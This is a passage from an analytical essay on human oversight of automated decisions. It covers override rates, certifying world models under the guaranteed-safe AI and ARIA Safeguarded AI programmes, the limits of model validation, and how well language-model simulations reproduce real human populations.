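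In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found it ineffective and potentially discriminatory. Counsellors accepted more than 99% of profiles, but these criticisms make it hard to believe they did so because they had examined the profiles and agreed. Still, the criticisms don't show how many individual profiles were wrong. In 2018 the Constitutional Court objected that parliament had not set out in law which data the tool could use, and the government decided to scrap it by December 2019.

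### What an override rate can show

Even a perfectly recorded override rate would prove little by itself. Suppose a system is right 99% of the time and makes 1,000 recommendations. A perfect reviewer overrides ten, or 1%, and a reviewer who approves everything unread overrides none. Someone who overrides 50 may look more diligent than either, but has rejected at least 40 correct recommendations.

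The relation can be written as an equation. Let *p* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the catch rate, and *f* the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer mistakenly rejects. Then:

override rate = *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

An organisation's logs usually record only the override rate. If 1% of the profiles in Poland were wrong, a figure used here only for illustration, the 0.58% override rate could mean either that counsellors caught 58% of the wrong profiles and changed no correct ones, or that they caught only 10% and changed about 0.5% of the correct ones.

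The figure is much more useful with an independent estimate of *p*, because the catch rate cannot exceed the override rate divided by *p*. If 20% of the Polish profiles had been wrong, counsellors could have caught at most 2.9% of the errors, even if every change they made was right. A low override rate is therefore strong evidence of failed review when the system is known to be poor, but weak evidence when the system is good. Detroit's facial recognition is an extreme case. If 96% of its matches were wrong, a careful investigator would have rejected almost all of them.

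High override rates need the same scrutiny. Green criticises developers and officials who cite overrides as proof of quality control. The judges he describes often disagreed with the tools, but much of their disagreement made outcomes worse. A rule that treated frequent agreement as a sign of neglect could also push reviewers to reject a few sound recommendations just to look careful.

One way to help distinguish justified agreement from neglect is to have independent experts decide a random sample of cases again, without seeing the system's recommendation. The sample has to include approved cases, since that is where the missed errors are. The organisation can then estimate *p* and check whether the overrides were correct. But if the system is right 99% of the time, a sample of 500 cases would contain only about five errors, too few to learn much about the reviewers.

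Planting known errors avoids that problem. If reviewers catch 40 of 100 planted errors, their catch rate on errors of that kind is probably between 30% and 50%. The river authority could put a six-day-old soil reading into an exercise and count how many officers notice. For floods that never come and plans that nobody carries out, this may be the only direct way to measure the catch rate. But operators stop trusting a computer that appears to fail too often, as Bainbridge recognised when she considered artificially raising the number of events to keep them alert. Planted errors also can't show whether reviewers would catch a kind of fault that nobody has thought of.

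Organisations can also check whether reviewers behave differently when a system gets worse. Allegheny's workers investigated more of the cases whose risk the faulty tool had understated, which is hard to explain if they were simply following its output. Records of time spent and files opened are weaker evidence. They can show that serious examination was impossible, as with a 15-second question, but an officer can keep a file open for an hour without thinking about it.

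### Proof before adoption, and automatic checks

Green wants to reverse the burden of proof, so that an agency should have to produce evidence that human oversight works before it adopts the system. He calls this institutional oversight because it puts the main responsibility on the agency's leaders instead of on the person overseeing the system.

The agency would first write a case for using the algorithm at all. Green would ban some uses outright, such as police facial recognition. For the rest, he asks how much individual discretion the decision needs and how strongly rigorous tests support the algorithm. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has proved reliable, the algorithm can mostly decide, and too much human involvement might make the results worse. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide alone. In mixed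 cases, people should decide by default and use the algorithm only where tests show that it improves their decisions.

Those tests would start with laypeople in a laboratory, because such studies are quick and cheap. They would continue with the officials who will use the system, and the agency would keep monitoring those officials after adoption. The agency would also have to publish its case and get approval from the public or an elected body. Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

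For the levee, this would mean running duty officers through past storms, some with corrupted inputs, and publishing how many faults they caught before the authority relied on their approval. If they caught few, the authority would have to change the system or stop counting the officer's approval as a safeguard. The test would be worth doing, but it would measure how officers perform in a trial, when they are alert and expect problems. If Bainbridge is right, they would probably do worse after two quiet years.

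Another remedy is to have machines do the monitoring. Bainbridge recommended automatic alarms for rare events that someone must notice quickly, "if necessary even alarms on alarms", and said that automatic systems should fail obviously. The levee software could refuse to recommend anything while a gauge wasn't reporting. Such a rule costs little, works at any hour and doesn't depend on anyone's concentration. But it catches only faults that somebody foresaw, and it can break without anyone noticing. Some processes also can't stop safely when an alarm sounds. A chemical plant may be able to shut down, but an aircraft in flight has to keep flying, and a dam in a storm has to release water on some schedule.

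Bainbridge wanted operators to keep their skills, so she suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator where that was impractical. If a person must check the computer's decisions in detail, she thought the computer should make them by methods and at a speed that the person can follow, even if other methods would be technically better. A river authority that followed this advice might prefer a simpler forecast that its officers could work through.

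### Whether accountability survives without a reviewer

Defenders of human approval reply that removing the human approver also removes someone who can answer for the decision. Elish sympathizes with operators but accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, because machines cannot be accountable to society in the same way. Green also rejects simply letting algorithms run without a human.

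Critics answer that accountability should fall on the people who had control. In the levee case, these are the people who chose the software, decided how it should handle missing readings and set the officer's workload. They too can give reasons and face consequences, and they had months to find the fault. A human reviewer also doesn't guarantee accountability to the person affected. Unemployed people in Poland met a counsellor in person, but they could not see which answers the counsellor had ticked, some never learned their profile, and none could appeal against it.

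This answer is persuasive about blame, but moving responsibility up the organisation creates other problems. Responsibility spread over programmers, managers and suppliers can be hard to pin on anyone, and Elish cites the Therac-25 as an example of this too. The public learned of its overdoses nearly two years after the first one. A town that may flood tonight also needs someone who can change the schedule before morning, and an inquiry into the authority's purchasing decisions will come too late. The authority could keep a duty officer who has the power to intervene, but not treat the officer's signature as evidence that anyone has checked the simulation.

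## The view that people should certify the model, not each decision

Some researchers think people should do most of their checking before the storm, when the river authority has years to examine its world model, because the duty officer has only minutes on the night. Specialists would go through the model slowly and as a group, and the authority would decide which risks are acceptable. Software would then test each recommendation against the model and those limits on risk, and block any that failed.

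This arrangement suits people better than nightly approval does. Specialists can collect data, argue, and return to a doubtful assumption the following week. A program can also check a computer's decisions as fast as they are made, which Bainbridge thought a human operator could not do. The work per decision also falls with use, since a year spent on a river model can serve a thousand storms instead of one. US bank regulators already expect validators to examine models in roughly this way, but the automatic check on every later decision is new.

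### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of designs based on this principle. They argue that testing alone can't justify enough confidence in a system that could do great harm, because testers may miss the dangerous case. They compare this to early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and engineers cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade once they had better theory.

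Their designs have three parts. The *world model* takes a state of the world and an action, and returns what could happen next. It can return a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, because some unknowns have no well-grounded probability. The *safety specification* gives each pairing of a controller with a world model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the levee overtops. The *verifier* is an algorithm that computes this number or proves a limit on it. The controller may operate only if the result falls within a permitted range.

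In the levee case, the specification might allow people to stay at home only if the chance of overtopping is at most 5%. If a gauge stops reporting, a careful world model would include every level of soil wetness consistent with the remaining evidence, and the verifier would have to consider the worst of them. The working gauge's reading gives a risk of 9%, so the verifier could not certify staying at home. But if the model treats the old reading as a fact, the verifier will certify a risk of 4% with a proof that contains no mistake.

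The same method can cover human behaviour. The model lists what the dam crew might do, rather than predicting whether they will be late, and the plan has to be safe in every case. This keeps the model readable, but a long list makes it hard to certify anything. For example, if the list includes the crew not turning up at all, perhaps no schedule will pass.

A proof therefore certifies that a particular controller meets a particular specification in a particular model. People don't need to read the proof, which may be enormous, because it can be checked by a program of a few hundred lines, short enough for them to inspect. They do need to trust the specification and the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues count this as an advantage because regulators and the public can challenge written assumptions. Residents below the dam could dispute the 5% limit, or the rule for silent gauges, long before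 a storm.

How much trust the model deserves depends on how people made it. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models on a scale from 0 to 5 by the safety each kind would provide if it worked:

- At level 0 there is no explicit model, only assumptions buried in the training data.
- Level 1 is a learned simulator that nobody can look inside.
- Level 2 is a learned system that generates models of cause and effect. People test it by checking whether it gives enough credence to models that scientists have proposed.
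- Level 3 consists of models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited.
- Level 4 consists of models formally proved to be faithful simplifications of the laws of physics.
- Level 5 needs no model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world.

One system can mix levels, with a strict model for its sensors and a looser one for the people around it.

### How people would review the model

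In 2024 Dalrymple began a programme along these lines at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. The programme aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that lets another AI system act only within agreed limits. AI assistants would help to write the world model, but Dalrymple (2024) writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's founding thesis, that such models "must be audited by teams of humans". Trust in everything the gatekeeper certifies depends on these models, so they must be written in a language that people can read.

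*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an explanation by Kolly and Segerie that Dalrymple proofread, describes a more sweeping version of the idea. Language models close to human ability would gather scientific knowledge into one enormous formal model covering several scales, from chemistry upwards. Kolly and Segerie write, "Humans would verify the world model line by line." A version-control system, like those programmers use to track changes to code, would store each edit along with the approvals and objections of the people with a stake in it.

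If a specialist can check 200 lines an hour, reading a model of a million lines would take 5,000 hours, or about three years of one person's work. A team could do that once, but it would have to repeat part of the work whenever the model changed. Finding qualified readers may be harder, because the plan relies on infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of how to reason under uncertainty when nobody can assign probabilities. Kolly and Segerie report a claim that only three people fully understood the main series of writings on it. They suggest that friendlier software could help experts who aren't mathematicians.

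Reading a model line by line is also a poor way to notice omissions. The levee software might have no errors in any line and still fail to cover a gauge that stops sending data. Reviewers therefore also need to see the model run. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a February call for proposals, offered £14.2 million for review software and for the underlying system that stores models and checks proofs. The review software would help experts audit and edit models, update them after a counterexample, and look through *sample trajectories*, which are single simulated histories such as one storm followed hour by hour. A hydrologist who saw the simulated river fall during heavy rain would know that something was wrong.

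A few samples can miss a rare fault. If the model goes wrong in 1% of its storms, someone who looks at 50 random ones has about a 60% chance of seeing nothing unusual. Good software would therefore search for strange cases instead of sampling at random, and ARIA's later plans include tools that show an auditor edge cases and hidden assumptions.

ARIA intended to judge the interfaces by having the programme's own researchers rate how relevant and useful they were. Those ratings would not measure how many errors an auditor finds, but a test with planted errors could, as with duty officers. Such a test matters because an auditor can rubber-stamp a model just as an officer can rubber-stamp a schedule, and an auditor who reads thousands of plausible lines from an AI assistant has reason to skim.

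### ARIA's change of direction

In November 2025 ARIA dropped a large part of the plan. It had been about to choose a team for the machine-learning work, which would have trained AI systems to build world models and produce proofs. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected, so he thought most of the abilities he had meant to fund would soon arrive anyway. He already thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select no applicant.

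*Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis from May 2026, adds a second reason. Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes that a timely international agreement to put powerful AI behind gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient instead. It moved £18 million from machine learning into tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and its first applications are in cybersecurity.

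Neither reason is evidence that people can't certify a model. If AI systems get better at writing models and proofs, human review becomes more important. Ammann agrees that as proofs multiply, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people must audit carefully. HASH, a software company, leads the work on how people would do this audit. In *Safeguarded AI*, its chief executive, Vilkinsons (2026), lists among its tools a browser-based editor for Petri nets, which are diagrams of processes that run in parallel. He also notes that the new thesis has stepped back from using machine learning to build world models, which HASH is still paying to develop.

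The move to cybersecurity limits how much the programme can show about simulations. Software is a favourable case, because engineers can describe a program and the chip it runs on far more exactly than a river. An American military research programme called HACMS has already built software with proved components, and these withstood professional attackers, even on a manned helicopter. Success with a firewall, which Dalrymple named as his leading candidate for a demonstration, would not establish that anyone can certify a model of a flood.

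Ammann keeps scientific models in the plan, such as those of epidemics and the climate, but suggests that the goal for them may have to shift "from correctness to consistency". A consistent flood model doesn't contradict itself, but it can still predict flooding in the wrong place.

### How model error weakens the proof

The usual measure of dependence on the model is the *total variation distance* between two probability distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any single event. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024) uses it to extend safety guarantees from a learned model to the real environment.

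Let *D* be the distance between the real river's possible histories and the modelled river's. "The levee overtops" is one event in those histories, so its real and modelled probabilities can differ by at most *D*. If the verifier has proved a limit on the modelled risk, it follows that:

true risk ≤ proved risk + *D*

It is hard to estimate *D* directly, because it concerns whole histories. But a simulation proceeds in steps, and it is easier to ask how wrong the model can be about the next step. *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (2026) proves that *D* is at most the sum of the one-step errors. If no step is wrong by more than *ε* and there are *T* steps, then:

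true risk ≤ proved risk + *T* × *ε*

The errors add up over the steps. Suppose the real river and the modelled one are paired so that they share random outcomes as far as possible. While the two still agree, they diverge at the next step with a probability of at most *ε*. If *ε* is 0.1%, the chance that they diverge within 100 steps is at most 100 × 0.1%, or 10%. A proved risk of 1% then guarantees only that the true risk is at most 11%. Dalrymple and colleagues multiply instead of adding. If a model is wrong with a probability of at most 0.1% per step, a plan proved safe for 100 steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90.5%.

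A three-day flood forecast in quarter-hour steps has 288 steps. With the same one-step error, the 4% proved for the levee guarantees only that the real figure is no more than 32.8%, which is useless for checking a threshold of 5%. *RECREG* (2026) calculates the largest one-step error that keeps the total error within a given limit, which is that limit divided by the number of steps. The river model would need a one-step error below about 0.0035% to keep the total within one percentage point. Running more simulated storms would not help, because extra runs reduce the sampling error in the 4% but not the model's own error.

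These are worst-case figures. The true risk could be lower than the proved limit, because errors may cancel out or concern things that don't affect the levee. A limit of 32.8% means only that the proof can't rule out a risk that high.

The derivation also assumes that the model and the river start from the same state. In the levee case they don't, because the outdated soil reading introduces an error before the first step. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the laws of physics don't supply the initial conditions, which have to come from observations, with a cautious allowance for what the observations leave uncertain.

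Critics may object that the world is too complicated for this approach. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model yields a weak guarantee instead of a false one. They add that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least makes them explicit. Both points are fair, but no proof can supply the size of *ε*, because that is a claim about the world. Someone has to estimate it from data, and the estimate is reliable only in conditions like those in which the data were collected.

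### Learned simulators and the five levels

Nobody has a trustworthy value for the error in the generative video simulators that developers now use to test driving software. Oefinger and colleagues explain that engineers can measure the gap between a conventional simulator and reality, but a generative simulator produces futures that nobody has recorded. Engineers have nothing to compare those futures with, so the simulator itself becomes the untested component.

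The way such simulators learn adds to the problem. Most learn from logs of human driving, so they must extrapolate when the software under test brakes or swerves in ways that people seldom do. A river model trained on a dam's records would have the same limitation, because the records contain only the gate settings that past operators used. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, makes a related point about cause and effect. A model can learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility without showing engineers how safety changes when visibility gets worse during a drive. The assumptions and operating limits that a safety case depends on are often not part of the model.

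Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels of evidence, adapted from how engineers accredit conventional simulators. A simulator must satisfy each level before it can qualify for the next.

| Level | What users may claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| L0, generation quality | The footage looks plausible; its verdicts have no standing | Scores for visual realism and smoothness over time |
| L1, action-robust | The simulated world responds to the driver's actions | Different commands lead to systematically different footage |
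| L2, envelope-declared | Verdicts are valid within stated conditions and for a stated length of time | A declared range of training conditions, a limit on drift, and detection and refusal of anything outside |
| L3, failure-attributable | Testers can tell a simulator's failure from a driving failure | Known signs of failure outside the range, and a procedure for assigning the cause |
| L4, verdict-transfer-validated | Within the envelope, good results in simulation predict good results on the road | A measured correlation between simulated and real outcomes |

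Up to L1, a simulator's results are not evidence of safety. A simulated car that turns left on command shows that the simulator responds to the controls, but the turn may be impossible for a real car.

### The test on Vista and Epona

Oefinger and colleagues tried the lower levels on two openly available driving simulators, Vista from 2024 and Epona from 2025. They used 400 clips, spread evenly over eight manoeuvres such as curving left or stopping. Each simulator generated a video of the drive from a commanded path. They then used a separate program, trained to work out from the video which manoeuvre the car had made and where it had gone.

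Vista produced more realistic video. On the standard measure of distance from real footage, where lower is better, it scored 151.3 against Epona's 159.4. On a second measure, more sensitive to faults in motion, Vista's lead was wider, at 51.6 against 86.1. But Epona followed commands much better. It carried out the right manoeuvre in 54% of clips, compared with 33% for Vista and 12.5% expected by chance. Epona's car was on average 2.35 metres from the commanded path, and Vista's 4.56 metres. Both models handled starting and stopping badly.

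The researchers also measured how long each simulator stayed close to its instructions. They allowed an average error of 1.8 metres, half the width of an American traffic lane. Vista exceeded that limit after 1.6 seconds and Epona after 3.2 seconds. A developer who chose a simulator by how its footage looked would have picked Vista, which exceeded the limit in half the time.

Comparing two simulators can show that realism and obedience don't always go together, but not how often this happens. The comparison was slightly uneven, because the team scored existing Vista videos but generated the Epona ones through its own adapter. The program that analysed the videos is off by 0.77 metres on average even with real footage, but that is too little to explain a gap of more than two metres.

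More important, the test compared each video with the command, not with what a real car would have done, so it covers L0, L1 and one component of L2. No one has shown that either simulator gives valid verdicts.

Much of the rest does not exist yet. No general method defines a simulator's envelope and reliably detects when an input falls outside it. L3 needs records of real failures, which are scarce and differ between fields. An encouraging result for L4 is that WorldGym, a simulator for robots that handle objects, could rank control programs in the same order as they rank in reality. Nobody has tested whether the five levels are sufficient or in the right order.

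The more ambitious proposal is also unfinished. Dalrymple and colleagues say it is difficult to build accurate and readable world models, write precise specifications and produce proofs at large scale. ARIA's programme runs until the end of 2027, and Ammann says it is an open question how quickly its methods can spread from cybersecurity to other areas of engineering and to decision support.

### When conditions change

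Even a sound certificate can go out of date. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has driven a million miles without trouble. If other drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them, that record no longer shows that the car is safe. They think designers should assume that such changes will happen, partly because powerful AI will itself create new situations. Rivers change too, and a developer may pave the fields upstream, so that rain reaches the dam hours sooner than in the storms the hydrologists used for validation.

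Supporters of certification answer that the certificate should state where it applies. The developer declares an operating envelope, and the system gives no verdict outside it. The levee software, for instance, might give no advice on any storm larger than those in its records. While the system runs, monitors compare incoming observations with the model's predictions and withdraw the guarantee if the two diverge. Certificates can also expire, so the system must pass verification again before it continues.

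Refusal is safe only if something else can take over, since a dam in a storm or a moving car still needs controlling. Dalrymple therefore wants a backup policy that performs worse but is provably safe in a wider range of situations. For the dam, this might combine an early evacuation with a simple, cautious rule for the gates.

It is also hard to tell when a system has left its envelope. One technique Oefinger and colleagues suggest is conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set a margin that errors in new cases should rarely exceed. This guarantee holds only if new cases statistically resemble the old ones, and they may not when conditions change. Another technique trains several models and treats disagreement between them as a warning, but models trained on the same records can all make the same mistake and so produce no warning.

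Both techniques would miss the silent gauge if they checked only the values of the inputs, because a soil reading from six days ago would be well within the range of past data. The envelope would have to include each input's age as well as its value, and someone would have to think of that beforehand. An auditor with months is better placed to do that than an officer with minutes, which supports moving effort from approving each decision to certifying the model. But an officer is still needed for cases where the software withholds its advice and the backup rule doesn't fit. The officer then has to decide in conditions that nobody planned for, with little recent practice.

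Certification also suits some subjects better than others. Dalrymple wanted the first applications to be "known in principle", with broad scientific agreement and adequate measurements. He also wanted them to be "predictable in principle", so that small differences at the start don't overwhelm the result. His candidates included electricity grids and supply chains. Wars and housing policies are much less likely to meet those conditions. Some critics go further and argue that nobody can validate a model of any system open to outside influences.

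## The view that models of society and nature cannot be certified

Certifying a model requires showing that it matches the world. In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994), Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz argue that nobody can prove this for a model of nature, and they expect the same of many economic models. They were concerned with models that governments use to justify decisions, such as burying nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Their argument is mainly logical, so faster computers would not overcome it.

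### Why a good fit with the past proves little

Proof requires a closed system, in which nothing outside the stated assumptions can affect the answer. The equations inside a river model form a closed system, so programmers can check that a computer solves them correctly. But the river itself is an open system, and hydrologists never have complete data about it. They measure how easily water passes through the ground at a few small sites, then have to choose one value for a block of land that may be kilometres wide. They fill the gaps in their data with assumptions that may not hold at the next site.

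Different models can also fit the same record. Suppose every storm on record brought 100 mm of rain, and the river received the equivalent of 40 mm each time. In one model, the soil absorbs 60% of the rain. In another, it absorbs 70%, and groundwater adds a steady 10 mm. Both models give 40 mm for every past storm, so the record can't show which is right. In a 200 mm storm, the first model gives 80 mm and the second gives 70 mm. If the levee can hold back 75 mm, only the first model predicts a flood.

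Two mistakes in a model can cancel out and make it look correct. Modellers often try to guard against this by tuning the model on part of the observed data and testing it on the rest. Oreskes and colleagues say that models usually do poorly on this test and that modellers then tune them again, so the held-back data no longer provides an independent test.

A successful prediction therefore confirms a model only partly. Many varied successes make a model more credible, but they can't rule out a rival that would have predicted the same things. Conditions may also change, so a model that has predicted well may stop doing so. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies that compared groundwater models' predictions with what later happened, and none of the models had predicted accurately. Five studies are a small sample, but the failures show that the problem is practical as well as logical.

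People who hold this view still think models are useful for exploring "what if" questions, finding which data are most needed and challenging existing beliefs. They object to words like "validated", which suggest that a model has passed a test once and for all.

### Model-land and the way out of it

Thompson and Smith (2019), in *Escape from model-land*, use "model-land" for the world inside simulations, where researchers compare models with other models and everything is well defined. People often treat results that hold there as results about the real world. Anyone who reads the levee system's 4% as the real town's risk is implicitly assuming the model is perfect.

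Forecasters handle uncertainty about the present by running a model many times from slightly different starting conditions, but this works fully only if the equations are right. In a chaotic system, a small error in the equations can grow until the whole set of runs is misleading. Thompson and Smith call this the hawkmoth effect, after the butterfly effect, in which a small error in the starting conditions grows. They accept that an imperfect model may still give useful forecasts for quite a long time.

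Some events can't happen in a model, no matter how many times it is run. For example, many central banks used economic models without a financial sector, which may have made a banking collapse like that of 2007–08 impossible to simulate.

One way to find out how far to trust a model is to make repeated predictions about the real world and score them. Where that is impossible, experts have to judge. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change relied on such judgment in 2013. It reported a range that contained 90% of its climate models' results for global temperature in 2100, but its experts put the chance that the real temperature would fall within that range at only about two-thirds.

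An adjustment like this could change the levee recommendation even if the simulation stays the same. Suppose a hydrologist thinks there is a 10% chance that the river model is badly wrong, and that the risk of overtopping would be 30% in that case. The overall risk is then 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 30%, or 6.6%, which is above the authority's 5% threshold. The hydrologist's 10% and 30% are also uncertain, and nobody can test them before the storm, but the duty officer can see them and ask where they came from.

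### The 2020 manifesto

In the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, 22 researchers published a manifesto for responsible modelling. In *Five ways to ensure that models serve society* (2020), Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues ask modellers to test their assumptions, avoid needless complexity, match each model to its purpose, consider the effects of publishing a number, and admit what they don't know.

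For the first of these, they want modellers to vary every uncertain input and equation together. This often reveals much more uncertainty than the modellers first reported. When three of the researchers did this for forecasts of how much farmland the world will irrigate, the estimates varied more than fivefold.

Their example of needless complexity is also from Yucca Mountain. The US Department of Energy built a model with 286 sub-models and thousands of parameters because regulators wanted a prediction of safety over a million years. But the time water takes to seep down to the waste was uncertain by a factor of about 1,000, so the other details hardly mattered. A reviewer could have studied the sub-models for months without getting any closer to knowing whether the site was safe.

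Saltelli and colleagues also criticise the precision of a British forecast that 510,000 people would die of Covid if the government did nothing. When the forecasters varied just one parameter, their estimates ranged from 410,000 to 550,000. The manifesto's larger complaint is that politicians pick models that support their plans and then hold the models responsible. It praises Anthony Fauci, then a US government epidemiologist, for telling a politician, "there is no number-answer to your question".

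### How researchers build a simulated population

Simulated populations are a harder case than simulated rivers because people have opinions, copy each other and react to policies. To build one, researchers choose whom to represent, often a sample that matches the census. They write a profile of each person and put it into a language model's prompt with a question, such as whether the person would support a cap on rents. The model answers as that person, and the researchers count the answers. To study group behaviour, they run the simulation in rounds and show each simulated person what others did in the previous round.

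A profile may contain only facts such as age, income and political party. A *digital twin* is more ambitious and represents one real individual. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave each twin its human counterpart's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning, spending and other subjects. The questions took people almost two and a half hours to answer on average.

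### How well simulated people match real ones

Some results are good. Peng and colleagues describe an earlier study that built simulated twins of more than 1,000 people from two-hour interviews. On a standard American social survey, the twins reproduced people's answers 85% as accurately as the people did when they answered the same questions again. In *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026), the sizes of the main effects among simulated people had a correlation of 0.915 with those among real people, although the human experiment had only 120 participants.

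Training a model on human data also improves its predictions. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. On studies it had not seen, its predictions matched the distribution of human answers 26% better than those of the same model without this training.

Peng and colleagues ran a much broader test, with 19 new studies and 164 outcomes, and got weaker results. They scored accuracy from 0 to 1 by how close each twin's answer came to its counterpart's:

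| How the answer was produced | Average accuracy | Average correlation with the real person |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Language model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Profile with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full twin, with more than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is less impressive than it sounds, because random answers score 0.629. The 500 answers helped the twins predict who would score higher than whom, but barely brought their responses closer to what each person said.

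A government would usually care more about averages than about individuals. The twins' mean answer differed from the human mean by an average of 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error of a survey of about ten people. The errors also didn't all cancel out across topics. Twins were more willing than people to pay taxes for health care, and more comfortable with algorithms that make hiring decisions. A minister who consulted the twins on either topic would get too favourable an answer.

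Most of these tests used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better overall. Later models might do better, but someone would have to repeat the comparison with real people to find out.

Agents also tend to give stereotyped answers. The full twins' answers were closer to those of twins with only demographic profiles than to those of the people they represented. They also varied less than the human answers for 154 of the 164 outcomes. *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025) likewise reports that twins' answers about trust in health care cluster around the middle.

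The missing spread can matter more than a wrong average. Suppose the river authority simulates whether 20,000 townspeople would obey an evacuation order. Their willingness to obey follows a bell curve, and anyone more than two standard deviations below average refuses. About 450 real people would refuse. If the simulated people have the right average but only 40% of the real spread, the same cut-off is five of their standard deviations below average, and almost certainly none of them refuses. The authority would then send no boats for the people who stayed. *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* therefore recommends including human participants when a study depends on the extremes of a distribution.

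### Group behaviour that researchers put in themselves

Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) repeated a large human experiment with language-model agents in place of people in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*. Each player chose whether to cooperate with its neighbours in a network. If a neighbour cooperated, the player earned 7 points by cooperating too or 10 by refusing. If the neighbour refused, the player earned nothing from that neighbour.

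The researchers tried nine models and kept the one whose overall cooperation was closest to the human data. Like the human players, its agents cooperated less in the early rounds and then at a steadier rate. But on a grid-shaped network, the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates was 0.069 for agents and 0.170 for people, and the agents also responded differently to their neighbours' choices. On a less regular network, the standard deviations nearly matched, at 0.148 for agents and 0.158 for people.

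Two populations with different habits produced similar curves, which is an example of the problem that Oreskes and colleagues described. The match is also less impressive because trying nine models and keeping the closest partly tunes the result.

In other studies, the group behaviour may not emerge from the agents at all. The September 2026 revision of *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reports an audit of 576 simulation studies against six principles, such as giving agents varied profiles and not telling them how to behave. It found that 91.1% broke at least one. One earlier study of how fake news spreads instructed its agents to "demonstrate confirmation bias", so it could hardly show that the bias arose without prompting.

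Agents may also be able to identify what the researchers are looking for. When the auditors showed six leading models the instructions from these studies, the models identified the underlying experiment in 65.2% of cases, compared with 50.8% in an earlier check of 39 papers with older models. The samples differ, but the rise suggests that more capable models may be worse stand-ins for people who have never heard of the experiment. When the auditors re-ran five well-known simulations under stricter rules, the reported group effects often disappeared or reversed.

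Only 36.1% of the studies with enough information to judge compared their agents with data from real societies. Many others used a simplified mathematical theory of how people behave, so they were testing one model against another.

### The policy that nobody tried

Even if a population passed all these tests, a difficulty that Luo and colleagues emphasise would remain. A policy simulation compares several futures, but only one of them happens. Suppose a city simulates a rent cap and a housing subsidy. Simulated rents rise by 2% under the cap and by 5% under the subsidy, so the city introduces the cap. If real rents then rise by 2%, the city has some evidence about its forecast for the cap but none about what the subsidy would have done, so the cap could still have been the wrong choice.

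Experiments can sometimes provide the missing evidence. Most of the validation studies above rely on randomized experiments with survey questions or games, and the city could similarly offer the subsidy in some randomly chosen districts and compare rents. But tenants and landlords move between districts, so a local trial may not predict the effects of a citywide policy. A comparable trial may not be possible for a national tax reform or a war.

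### Three preconditions for using simulated populations

Luo and colleagues respond with three preconditions that officials should meet before they let such simulations influence policy.

- **Do not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical output.** Past records may reflect discrimination, so a model that matches them can present its effects as a finding. Developers should test the simulation against what the community itself reports and disclose which differences within the group it can't capture. If they can't do this, officials should exclude the group from the simulation's scope and say so prominently.
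- **Do not simulate people without their participation.** Members of the community should help choose the scenarios, the outcomes and the assumptions about behaviour before anyone builds the model. Later they should be able to read the results in plain language and formally contest the interpretation.
- **Do not simulate without accountability.** The official record should name who commissioned the simulation, chose its scenarios and validated it. The body that commissions it should not control its validation, and people whom the policy affects need a way to challenge it.

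The third precondition resembles the independence that US bank regulators expect of people who challenge models. The other two give a role to people who know the subject from experience but can't read code, which the arrangements for certifying models mostly don't do. A tenant, for example, may know that neighbours sublet rooms informally, which no housing record would show.

Luo and colleagues go too far, though, when they count any conflict between a simulation and a community's account as a failure of the model. People can misreport or mispredict their own behaviour, so a conflict is a good reason to investigate but doesn't show whether the model or the community's account is wrong.

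Their preconditions also address a danger that more accurate models would make worse. An accurate simulation of how immigrants respond to policy could help a government improve services or make deportations more effective. Even if the model were certified, an official would still have to decide which use to approve.

Luo and colleagues' boldest claim is that when legislators lack the knowledge to question a simulation's assumptions, as they often do, the simulation "does not inform their judgment but rather substitutes for it". A debate about what tenants and landlords owe each other can then become a technical discussion of projected rents, which shifts power to the modelling team and whoever hired it.

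The claim is plausible, but they offer no evidence of how often it happens. Saltelli and colleagues describe politicians who instead decide first and then find a model to justify the decision. These politicians keep their own judgement and use the simulation to shield it from criticism. Better training might help a legislator who defers to a model but would do little about one who looks for a convenient result. Naming who chose the scenarios could help in both cases.

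### Whether the argument proves too much

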